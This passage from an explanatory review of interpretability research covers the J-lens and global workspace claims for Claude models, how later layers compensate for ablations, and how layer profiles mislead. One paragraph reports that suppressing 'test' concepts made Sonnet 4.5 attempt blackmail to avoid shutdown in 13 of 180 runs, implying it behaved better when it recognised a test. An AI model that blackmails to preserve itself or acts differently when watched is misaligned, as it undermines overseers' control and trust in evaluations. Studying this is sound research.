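| How far a few words stand out from the rest | Hardly at all | Clearly | Less |
| How often the same top word persists across nearby tokens | Near chance | Often | Falls back towards chance |
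| Share of the stream's dimensions that J-lens vectors cover | Small | Large | Larger still |

One example shows what the regions are supposed to do. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top token across a range of middle layers was "orange", which was not in the sentence and which the model was not about to write. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", the next piece of "crookedly".

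In some models, the change between blocks is more gradual or the middle block splits into smaller ones. Gurnee and colleagues also note that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

### Changing an intermediate concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" as follows:

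h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

Here V contains the two J-lens vectors, c contains the activation's coordinates along them, and c′ contains the same two coordinates swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

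The "spider" vector might contain a little of the "8" vector, so that exchanging it alters the answer directly. If so, exchanging the intermediate ("spider") and exchanging the answer ("8") should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth across successful trials.

This is good evidence for order and dependence, since the model computed a new answer from the new concept. The size of the gap is less certain, because an exchange can work only where the lens can already find the concept. Exchanging two coordinates does nothing if both are near zero. If the model computes a concept earlier, but in a form the lens misses, the concept would seem to form later than it does.

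An arithmetic problem provides evidence that depends less on the lens. When Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 became the top entry in the J-lens at around layer 71, 42 at around layer 79, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then tested each depth without the lens. They computed the difference between the average activations for problems where the first sum was 21 and for problems where it was another number, and added this difference to the residual stream at a single layer. This changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 at around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

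A further test on Sonnet 4.5 shows that later steps use these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the inserted number merely pushed the model towards a particular output, it should have had the same effect in both places.

In the arithmetic example, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Because 21, 42 and 49 are all numbers, the example shows a sequence of steps rather than a progression to more abstract or more action-related content. The spider question comes closer to meeting the content condition, because the model first identifies what the prompt describes and then produces the answer.

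These results seem to conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B work largely independently, because the arithmetic steps in Opus 4.5 all appear after 70% of its depth. But the models differ, and the measure Csordás and colleagues used can miss a small signal that has a large effect on the answer.

### A small component with most of the effect

The J-space may carry such a signal. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space component, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

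| What they exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the concept could not enter the J-space. This suggests that later layers use the remainder to write the concept into the J-space, and that the answer depends on what they write. Du and colleagues' study of reflection did not include this control.

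The J-space has an advantage in such tests because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output. That would readily explain why changing the "China" component makes the model say "China", but it explains less well why the model gives a different fact that follows from the new country. The experiment is therefore evidence that one representation affects another, but it does not establish where the workspace begins or ends.

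### Removing the J-space over a band of layers

Each exchange changes one chosen concept. To see what the J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at each token, over a band of layers. They kept the components for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning rather than just block the answer.

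They ran light, medium and heavy versions on Sonnet 4.5. The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. It also pushed translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores barely changed for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical and extracting answers from a passage. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

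A "heavier" ablation covers a different range of layers rather than more directions at each layer, so strength and location vary together. If the heavy version does more harm than the light one, the added layers may have a special role, or the harm may come from removing more overall. Telling these explanations apart would require ablating bands of equal width at different depths, or varying the number of directions removed over one fixed band. The random-direction control covers only the medium range.

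The spared words may also help explain the contrast between tasks. In sentiment classification, the concept the model needs, such as "positive", is a likely output, so the ablation may not remove it. The hidden step in a two-step question is usually not a likely output, so the ablation can remove it. The ablation removes at most ten J-lens vectors at a time, while about 25 are typically active at once in the workspace layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates the ablation when it describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely".

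A concept can also affect behaviour without passing through the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages, even though the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. If a model flatters its users as automatically as it continues a Spanish text, removing the J-space might not stop the flattery.

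### Avoiding a word and saying it

One experiment in the appendix compares two depths more fairly. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the J-lens vector for the implied country at layers 38 to 54 or at layers 75 to 92, on 63 items that the model normally handled well under both instructions.

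Removing the vector for France at the later layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was instructed to name the country or to avoid naming it. Removing the vector at the earlier layers had almost no effect when the model was supposed to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. An equally large change along another country's vector had a smaller effect. The earlier representation therefore seems to help the model suppress the word, and the later one seems to help produce it.

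Both bands contain five of the sampled layers, so a difference in width cannot explain the result. The size of the removed component may still differ between the bands, but that alone would not readily explain why ablation makes the word more likely in one band and less likely in the other. These opposite effects are therefore some of the best evidence in the paper that the same concept has different roles at different depths.

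It is also a problem for the claim of three regions. Both bands lie inside the proposed workspace, but the representation at layers 75 to 92 already acts like an intention to say the word, a function the claim assigns to the motor region. The boundary at layer 92 therefore cannot mark where the model starts preparing its output.

### Experiential language and suspicion of a test

Two of the ablations concern behaviour more directly. In the first, models described their own stream of consciousness while Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at layers 38 to 54. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently, but more mechanically and with much less language about experience. With other changes of the same size, the models used about as much of this language as usual. In Sonnet 4.5 before the ablation, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of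 the tokens and layers examined.

The effect extends beyond how a model describes itself. It also appeared when the models described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, and in short stories, whose quality fell only slightly. Gurnee and colleagues chose layers 38 to 54 because ablating later layers or more directions tended to make the text incoherent, so the experiment does not show that experiential language depends especially on those layers. In Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its style changed at all.

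The second ablation used the scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" throughout the workspace layers. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

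This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offers a simpler possible explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The ablation may just stop the model from writing words like "test", and a model that has not written that it is being tested may act differently afterwards. Because the ablation covered the whole workspace at once, it also does not show which layers matter.

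### Boundaries in the model or in the lens

Every measurement in the table of regions comes from the J-lens, so a change at layer 38 or 92 could be a change in how well the lens works. Near the end of the model, J_l approaches the identity matrix and the lens becomes the model's own output step. Its top word must therefore come to match the next token, even in a model whose layers all do the same kind of work. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the boundary between workspace and motor representations partly after seeing the results, without a principled definition of the difference.

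The lens may fail in the early layers because it uses one average matrix to stand for all the remaining layers, and this approximation may be poor when most layers are still to come. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or hold them in a form the lens cannot detect. Other methods do find concepts there. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors responded to emotional words in the early layers of the same model, Sonnet 4.5.

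Gurnee and colleagues' main reply is an experiment that can do without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

At each layer, they measured how far the resulting activation h_α lay along the line from B's normal activation to A's:

share = (h_α − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

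A share of 0 means the activation matches B, and 1 means it matches A. In early layers the share rose smoothly as the blend changed. From around layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, as if the model represented only one country at a time. With the most ambiguous blends, activations in middle and late layers mostly resembled those for one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

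This is the best evidence that something changes in the model itself, since a fault in the lens could not produce it. But the transition sharpened mainly between layers 21 and 42, before the proposed boundary. The experiment also tested only the start of the workspace, covered 16 pairs of countries, and used blended inputs that never occur in ordinary text. In a separate measurement, made from the model's weights alone, the connections between MLP neurons and attention strengthened moderately around the same depth and weakened again soon after. Neither result supports a boundary at layer 92.

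The ambiguous-input results match a prediction of global workspace theory. The theory predicts that a stimulus enters the brain's workspace through "ignition", a sudden change after which one interpretation dominates. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, objected in the first draft of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition, and proposed testing inputs of graded strength. After seeing the ambiguous-input results, they accepted that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation in later layers. They still consider it unclear whether its capacity limits resemble those of the human workspace.

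In the brain, loops between regions sustain the workspace. A transformer has no such loops while it processes a token, but Dehaene and Naccache suggest that its successive layers could play the same role as successive moments in the brain. This would make a workspace plausible, but it would not show that the layers form a hierarchy, because a loop that keeps updating the same state is also a fair description of iterative refinement.

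### What replicated in another model

Nanda and two collaborators used 25 prompts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open 64-layer model. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, including that intermediate concepts appear in the lens. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something were moderately successful at changing the lens's contents. Tests with several languages and misspelled words also worked.

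The findings about stages replicated less well in Qwen. Comparing J-lens vectors across layers gave four or five bands, including two or three overlapping ones where Claude had a single workspace. On two-step questions, exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept, so Qwen did not show the pattern that supports the 17% gap in Claude. The arithmetic and rhyme-planning tests also failed to replicate.

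These failures are not strong evidence against the results in Claude. Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are closely related in the model's activations. Nanda also suspects that experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the other failures. Nanda finds the case for a shared store of intermediate results convincing, and considers the arithmetic result in Claude stronger because average activations pointed to the same layers as the lens. But Nanda is not convinced of every detail of the store's structure, which include the three regions, and suspects that some may not generalise to other models.

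## How later layers compensate for an ablation

A component may matter even if ablating it barely changes a model's output, because later layers can compensate for its loss. Pandey, for example, found that zeroing a set of attention heads made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic, but zeroing the corresponding heads in Llama 70B had no clear effect. The heads may matter less in the larger model, or they may matter just as much but later layers compensate. The ablation alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the output is measured only after any compensation has happened.

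### Direct effects and total effects

A component affects the model's output in two ways. Its output passes through the unembedding and raises or lowers the logit of each token, which is its direct effect. It also changes the input to later layers, and therefore their output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes both. Suppose a component directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6. Later components must be contributing 1.4 more than before, which restores 70% of the loss.

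*The Hydra Effect* reported that, on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect for most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. The total effect might be expected to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. To find out why it was smaller, the researchers recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again.

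"The Hydra Effect" describes two ways that later layers compensate for an ablation. In one example, after the attention in layer 18 was ablated, the attention in layer 20 raised the logit of the original answer more than before. This is the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers had suspected that dropout during training caused such behaviour, but this model was trained without it.

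Attention accounted for much more of the compensation after early ablations than after an ablation at layer 23, when almost all of it came from late MLPs having a weaker effect than usual.

The paper also describes two simple circuits in which an ablation would have no effect at all. Let x be a component's contribution, normally equal to u, and let a later component add f:

- Erasure: f = −x. The total is always 0, with or without the ablation.
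- Self-repair: f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The total is always u.

Removing x gives the same null result in both circuits, but for different reasons. In the erasure circuit, the later component cancels x in the intact model and has nothing to cancel after the ablation. In the self-repair circuit, a backup switches on when x is removed.

### Normalisation and neurons that oppose a signal

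The compensation might have been a reaction to removing a whole attention layer, which is a large change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads in several model families, using general text. They still found compensation, but it was partial and erratic. Depending on the token, later components restored anywhere from almost none of a head's effect to more than all of it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

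Some of it does not involve any component responding. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer often points the same way as much of the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

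change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalisation scales up what remains after the ablation by 2% (S/S′ = 1.02). The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5, even though every other component's output is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe this figure as a rough guide. When they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could compensate, the logit of the correct token sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting it.

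They also traced the weaker suppression by late MLPs after ablation to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference looks like repair. They call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so there was no fixed set of compensating neurons to ablate alongside the head.

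### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

A deletion compares only two states of the model, intact and ablated, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that switches on when a signal disappears from one that was opposing the signal all along. In work published in October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the signal gradually.

Four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classified statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The outcome measure was the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for more than half of this difference.

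They then set the core to different doses λ, where λ = 1 is its normal value and λ = −1 is its value on the partner statement. At each dose, they measured what 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. Most of these directions were the outputs of single MLP neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall, E, is positive when the direction supports the right verdict and negative when it opposes it.

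Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, E followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, which works against the signal. By their test, 68 of the 81 directions followed this law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. For the other 13, γ was not reliably distinguishable from zero.

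One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false". Its fitted line is approximately E = −0.39 − 0.40λ. It opposes the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core at the midpoint. The neuron responds to the core in the same way throughout, and its opposition shrinks because the ablation leaves it with less to oppose. Someone who saw only those two states might mistake the 0.40 change for the action of a backup.

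Ahmad and colleagues mean this when they say that compensation is already present in the intact model. A counterweight can still support the answer overall. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.3, the direction contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.5 when λ is 0. It supports the answer in both cases, but more strongly after the ablation, like the attention in layer 20 of Chinchilla.

### A simplified additive example

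Suppose two components determine a logit. The earlier one contributes 4λ and the later one 0.5 − 1.5λ. This is a simplification, because the contributions Ahmad and colleagues measured are total effects, which need not add up this way.

| | Intact (λ = 1) | Ablated (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier component | 4 | 0 |
| Later component | −1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 0.5 |

Ablating the earlier component lowers the answer's logit by 2.5, although the component was directly contributing 4. Both numbers are correct, but 2.5 is the net effect of removing the component after later layers compensate, while 4 is its direct effect when it is present. A researcher who wants to know what the component does in an ordinary run could be badly misled by the smaller number.

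If the later component were a relay contributing 0.5 + 1.5λ, the total would fall from 6 to 0.5, an ablation effect of 5.5, which is larger than the direct contribution. So later layers can make the ablation effect either smaller or larger than a component's direct contribution.

The result also depends on the ablation's dose. In the earlier two-dimensional example, setting the component along a concept direction to zero was a dose of −1.56. In the additive example with a counterweight, that dose would produce a total of −3.4 and a drop of 6.4. Researchers rarely control the dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that two attention heads in GPT-2 small would receive under mean ablation. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs at one head, but for only 8% at the other.

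### Evidence for the dose law and its limits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three doses, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two new doses, λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5, depending on the model. This fit is hard to reconcile with neurons that stay flat until the signal has gone and then switch on. Many of the counterweights also changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it at a large enough dose. Normalisation cannot explain that change, since rescaling a negative contribution leaves it negative. In the three neurons they checked, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. This result doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shorten the stream as deleting it does.

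The same neurons responded in the base versions of the four models, so the effect comes from pretraining, not assistant training. The weights also partly predicted which directions would respond. Directions whose input weights aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested attention heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something. Earlier researchers had found backup heads for this task, which seemed to take over when the main heads were ablated. Ten heads were in layers that the intervention could reach, and seven of them followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that had been labelled backup heads. Another head had a curved response, but it became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled a head that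 passed the signal to it.

All this is good evidence that some apparent backups are really counterweights. The paper goes further and argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which is harder to accept for several reasons:

- The four larger models did only one task, with the answer read at one token. The experiments did not cover sycophancy, emotional tone or any other behaviour in free text.
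- A smooth curve predicted the held-out doses better than the straight line did. The curvature was slight, but beyond λ = −1 most responses levelled off and the line no longer held.
- The directions were chosen for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the model as a whole.
- By one measure, the main counterweights restored only 6% to 11% of the lost margin in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. By another, a single Gemma neuron restored 17% to 25%. Neither is close to the 70% in Chinchilla, though the tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

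Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that does not respond to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Such a component would be a real backup, and it would be easy to miss in a search for steady slopes.

### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

Whole layers can also oppose each other, even without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues (September 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to write partly against the one just before it. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. At −0.2, the second of two equally long contributions cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of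 each model. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

Researchers tested whether one layer was responding to the layer before it by rescaling the earlier layer's contribution before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed the contribution more when it was doubled and less when it was shrunk, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. This resembles compensation, but it concerns the direction of a layer's whole output, not its effect on an answer.

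The cancellation was selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer as a linear map and measured its response to the strongest parts of the previous layer's contribution. The responses clustered around −1, where the layer removed all of what the previous one had added, and +0.5, where it strengthened it by half. For neighbouring layers without the pattern, most responses were close to zero.

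One hypothesis, proposed without a test, is that one layer writes features for several interpretations and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. If this is right, a concept direction that a probe finds at one layer may represent an interpretation that the next layer would remove anyway, in which case ablating it would have little effect.

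Cancellation between neighbouring layers was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. Ahmad and colleagues still found counterweights in GPT-2 small, so this cancellation cannot be the only source of self-repair.

### Looped models that rebuild what an ablation removes

A later layer can also recompute the missing content. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (September 2026) shows this most clearly in Ouro, which runs the same 48 layers four times. Ouro recovered when the researchers removed one concept direction during the second pass, but mostly failed to recover when they removed ten. When they removed the single direction in the second, third and fourth passes, which left less opportunity to rebuild it, only 71% of answers stayed intact. Removing ten random directions left 87% to 97% of answers intact, so the damage from removing ten concept directions came from the particular content of those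 directions.

They also observed the recovery in another experiment, where they replaced one concept with another partway through a question and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they made the replacement in passes two to four, but in only 21% when they made it in the second pass alone. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked seventh among the possible next tokens by the end of the second pass. By the end of the fourth, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place.

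Replacing the concept in the fourth pass alone worked in only 25% of trials. That pass was the last, so later rebuilding cannot explain the failures. The original answer already ranked first, and the edit usually failed to displace it. An earlier intervention can instead fail because later computation undoes it.

The result was different in Huginn, another looped model, which runs a block of four layers 16 times and receives the encoded input again on each pass. Ablating a concept over the last few passes had the same effect as ablating it over a much longer stretch, while ablating it only in the passes before those had almost no effect. The two models differ in both training and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. An ordinary transformer does not reuse its layers, but its later layers can read the prompt through attention, so they may be able to rebuild some content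 in a similar way.

### The effect on a layer profile

Compensation changes the shape of a layer profile as well as its height, because the amount of compensation depends on depth. Suppose every layer directly adds 1 to a logit, and later layers restore 70% of the loss when a middle layer is removed, but nothing restores the loss when the last layer is removed. Ablation would then lower the logit by 0.3 for a middle layer and by 1 for the last layer. The decision would appear to happen at the end, although every layer contributed equally.

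In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects, even though these layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, because later layers relied on their output. A single ablation profile can therefore reflect mainly this reliance in the early layers, direct contributions minus compensation in the middle layers, and direct contributions alone in the final layers. The profile may peak where compensation is weakest rather than where the model does most of the relevant computation.

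Compensation can also make one behaviour appear to peak later than another. If the model can replace a missing agreement signal up to layer 20 but a missing factual signal only up to layer 12, the two ablation profiles will rise at different depths even if the model computes both signals at the same layer. Averaging over prompts can hide this, since Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair for the same head varied widely from token to token.

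Ablating several components together only partly solves the problem. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing one left the other carrying part of the signal. At low doses, disturbing both moved the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Testing one site at a time can therefore make each site look unimportant even when the pair is essential.

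### Compensation in hierarchical and redundant models

Compensation seems to be evidence of redundancy, and Rushing and Nanda discuss a version of iterative refinement that would produce such compensation. In this version, many heads may be able to do the same task. The first head to detect the task in the residual stream does it and writes a signal that it is done. If an ablation removes that head, the task remains and a later head does it instead.

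There is some evidence that later heads compensate for an ablated head because they no longer receive a signal that its task is complete. In GPT-2 Medium, adding a head's output back into its own input reduced the head's direct effect, as one would expect if the output included such a signal. When later "backup" heads were given the stream that earlier heads normally read, they began to do the earlier heads' job. But later layers do not seem to compensate for some basic heads, such as those that look back to the previous token, so the account may apply only to certain tasks.

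Compensation is just as compatible with hierarchy. A model might first identify a user's opinion, then retrieve the answer that matches it, and finally reduce its confidence in whichever answer is leading. Ablating the retrieval step would also weaken that final reduction, so the measured effect would be smaller than the retrieval step's contribution, even though each step depends on the one before.

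A counterweight is a later component that depends on an earlier result, so it meets the order and dependence conditions for hierarchical processing. It does not clearly meet the third condition, which concerns content, because the counterweights in the true-or-false task write much the same vocabulary of truth and falsehood as the core.

Ouro shows how sequential processing and compensation can occur together. Given a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", its first pass represents only words such as "footwear", and its second represents Italy. This looks like a sequence of steps from the description to the country. The later passes derive Italy again, so removing it once has little effect.

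## Different mechanisms that produce the same layer profile

Compensation is one of several reasons why a layer profile can mislead. Suppose a researcher removes a sycophancy direction at each layer in turn, finds the largest effects at layers 12 and 20, and concludes that the model processes sycophancy in two stages. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The same edit has different effects at different layers.
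2. The differences concern sycophancy and not general damage to the model.
3. A layer where the edit has a large effect does some of the work.
4. The layers that do the work form stages, and later stages use what earlier ones produce.

A layer profile can show only that the effects of ablation differ between layers. Concluding that transformers process behavioural concepts hierarchically requires further premises, each of which can be false even if the ones before it are true. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the experiment does not support it.

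### Edits that differ from layer to layer

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, as *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured in Gemma 2 2B. A steering vector of length 10 is 20% of a stream of length 50 but only 5% of a stream of length 200, so a steering profile may fall towards the end simply because the edit is relatively smaller there. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a relative strength alongside the raw coefficient:

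relative strength = length of the added vector / typical length of the stream at that layer.

Holding this ratio constant creates a different problem, because edits at two layers can match in absolute or relative size, but usually not in both. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales each edit by the stream's length at the chosen layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients produced edits about 2.5 times as large. At layer 24, the text became incoherent and measured steerability collapsed.

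*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how the choice of units can create a trend. With raw coefficients and a fixed layer, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer towards concepts such as Paris. But the raw vectors displaced between 12% and 27% of the stream, with no clear relation to model size. Correcting any one of the units, the outcome measure, or the choice of layer and strength removed the trend. The paper compared models, but the stream's length also varies between layers, so units could distort layer comparisons too. With comparable units and random directions as a control, steering still had a significant effect at every model size tested, up to 72 billion parameters.

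Directional ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, but it depends on having the right direction. Suppose a researcher fits one direction at layer 15 and removes it throughout the model. If the concept's direction rotates with depth, as Henry reports, the ablation removes less of the concept at layers further from 15. The profile then peaks at layer 15 regardless of how the model processes the concept.

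Fitting a new direction at each layer avoids this, but some of those directions will be more accurate than others. Let n be the number of examples in each group, and S the distance between the group averages relative to the spread within each group, as in Henry's separation measure. If sampling error is spread over many dimensions, the fitted direction differs from the true one by an angle θ, where approximately

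cos θ = 1 / √(1 + 2/(nS²)).

With 200 examples per group, cos θ is 0.98 at a layer where S is 0.5, but only 0.71 at a layer where S is 0.1. On new examples, ablation leaves a fraction sin θ of the distance between the group averages, which is 20% where S is 0.5 and 71% where S is 0.1. Ablation would therefore look weaker at the layer with poor separation even if the model relied on the concept equally at both layers.

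*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba-130M, a small model that uses a running state instead of attention. Jiang fine-tuned it to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but that direction carried no more variation than a random one. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could recover the answer, the model lost almost all of its accuracy.

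### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

Some layer will always have the largest measured effect, even if no layer matters. Suppose a researcher tests 32 irrelevant layers at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but the largest measured effect will still exaggerate that layer's true effect on average.

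Robbani (2026) measured this problem in *Readable, Faithful, Used* while searching Mistral-7B for places where the model's arrangement of demographic groups matched how those groups answer real surveys. When the labels were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the best rank correlation among 1,024 attention heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head scored 0.45 on the data used to select it but only 0.21 to 0.32 after correction, and which head scored highest was close to random. But one head in layer 11 remained significant for all six kinds of group, even after a strict correction for the number of heads, so careful selection can still find a real location.

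Ties between layers cause a similar problem. Jiang notes that when a probe is nearly perfect at several layers, the "best" layer depends on how the software breaks the tie.

A published peak may also not reappear when other researchers repeat the analysis. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that had placed social bias in the late layers. Of eight analyses using different models, references and labels, none reproduced the late concentration, and seven placed the bias earlier than expected by chance.

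### Damage that any behaviour would show

Whole-layer ablation can produce a sharp peak even when no concept is involved. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, while removing layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. Any behaviour that requires coherent text would therefore seem to depend on layer 11. The paper calls that layer the "model brain", but the damage caused by removing a layer is not enough evidence for that description.

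Damage to early layers also tends to spread, because every later layer builds on their output. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that disturbing certain neurons harmed grammar most when those neurons were in the early layers, and that small early errors compounded with depth. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studied Falcon-H1, which combines attention with components that keep a running state. Removing those components from the first third of the model cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 56.8% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. Removing them from the last third cut it only to 53.8%. An early peak for sycophancy would therefore be notable only if unrelated abilities lacked the same peak.

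Some ablation effects are too selective to be general damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, then tested six models on other tasks. Replacing language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Setting the neurons' activations to zero or to their average gave similar results. This is good evidence that ablation can be specific, but it concerns small sets of neurons, not whole layers.

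### Activations that never occur in normal use

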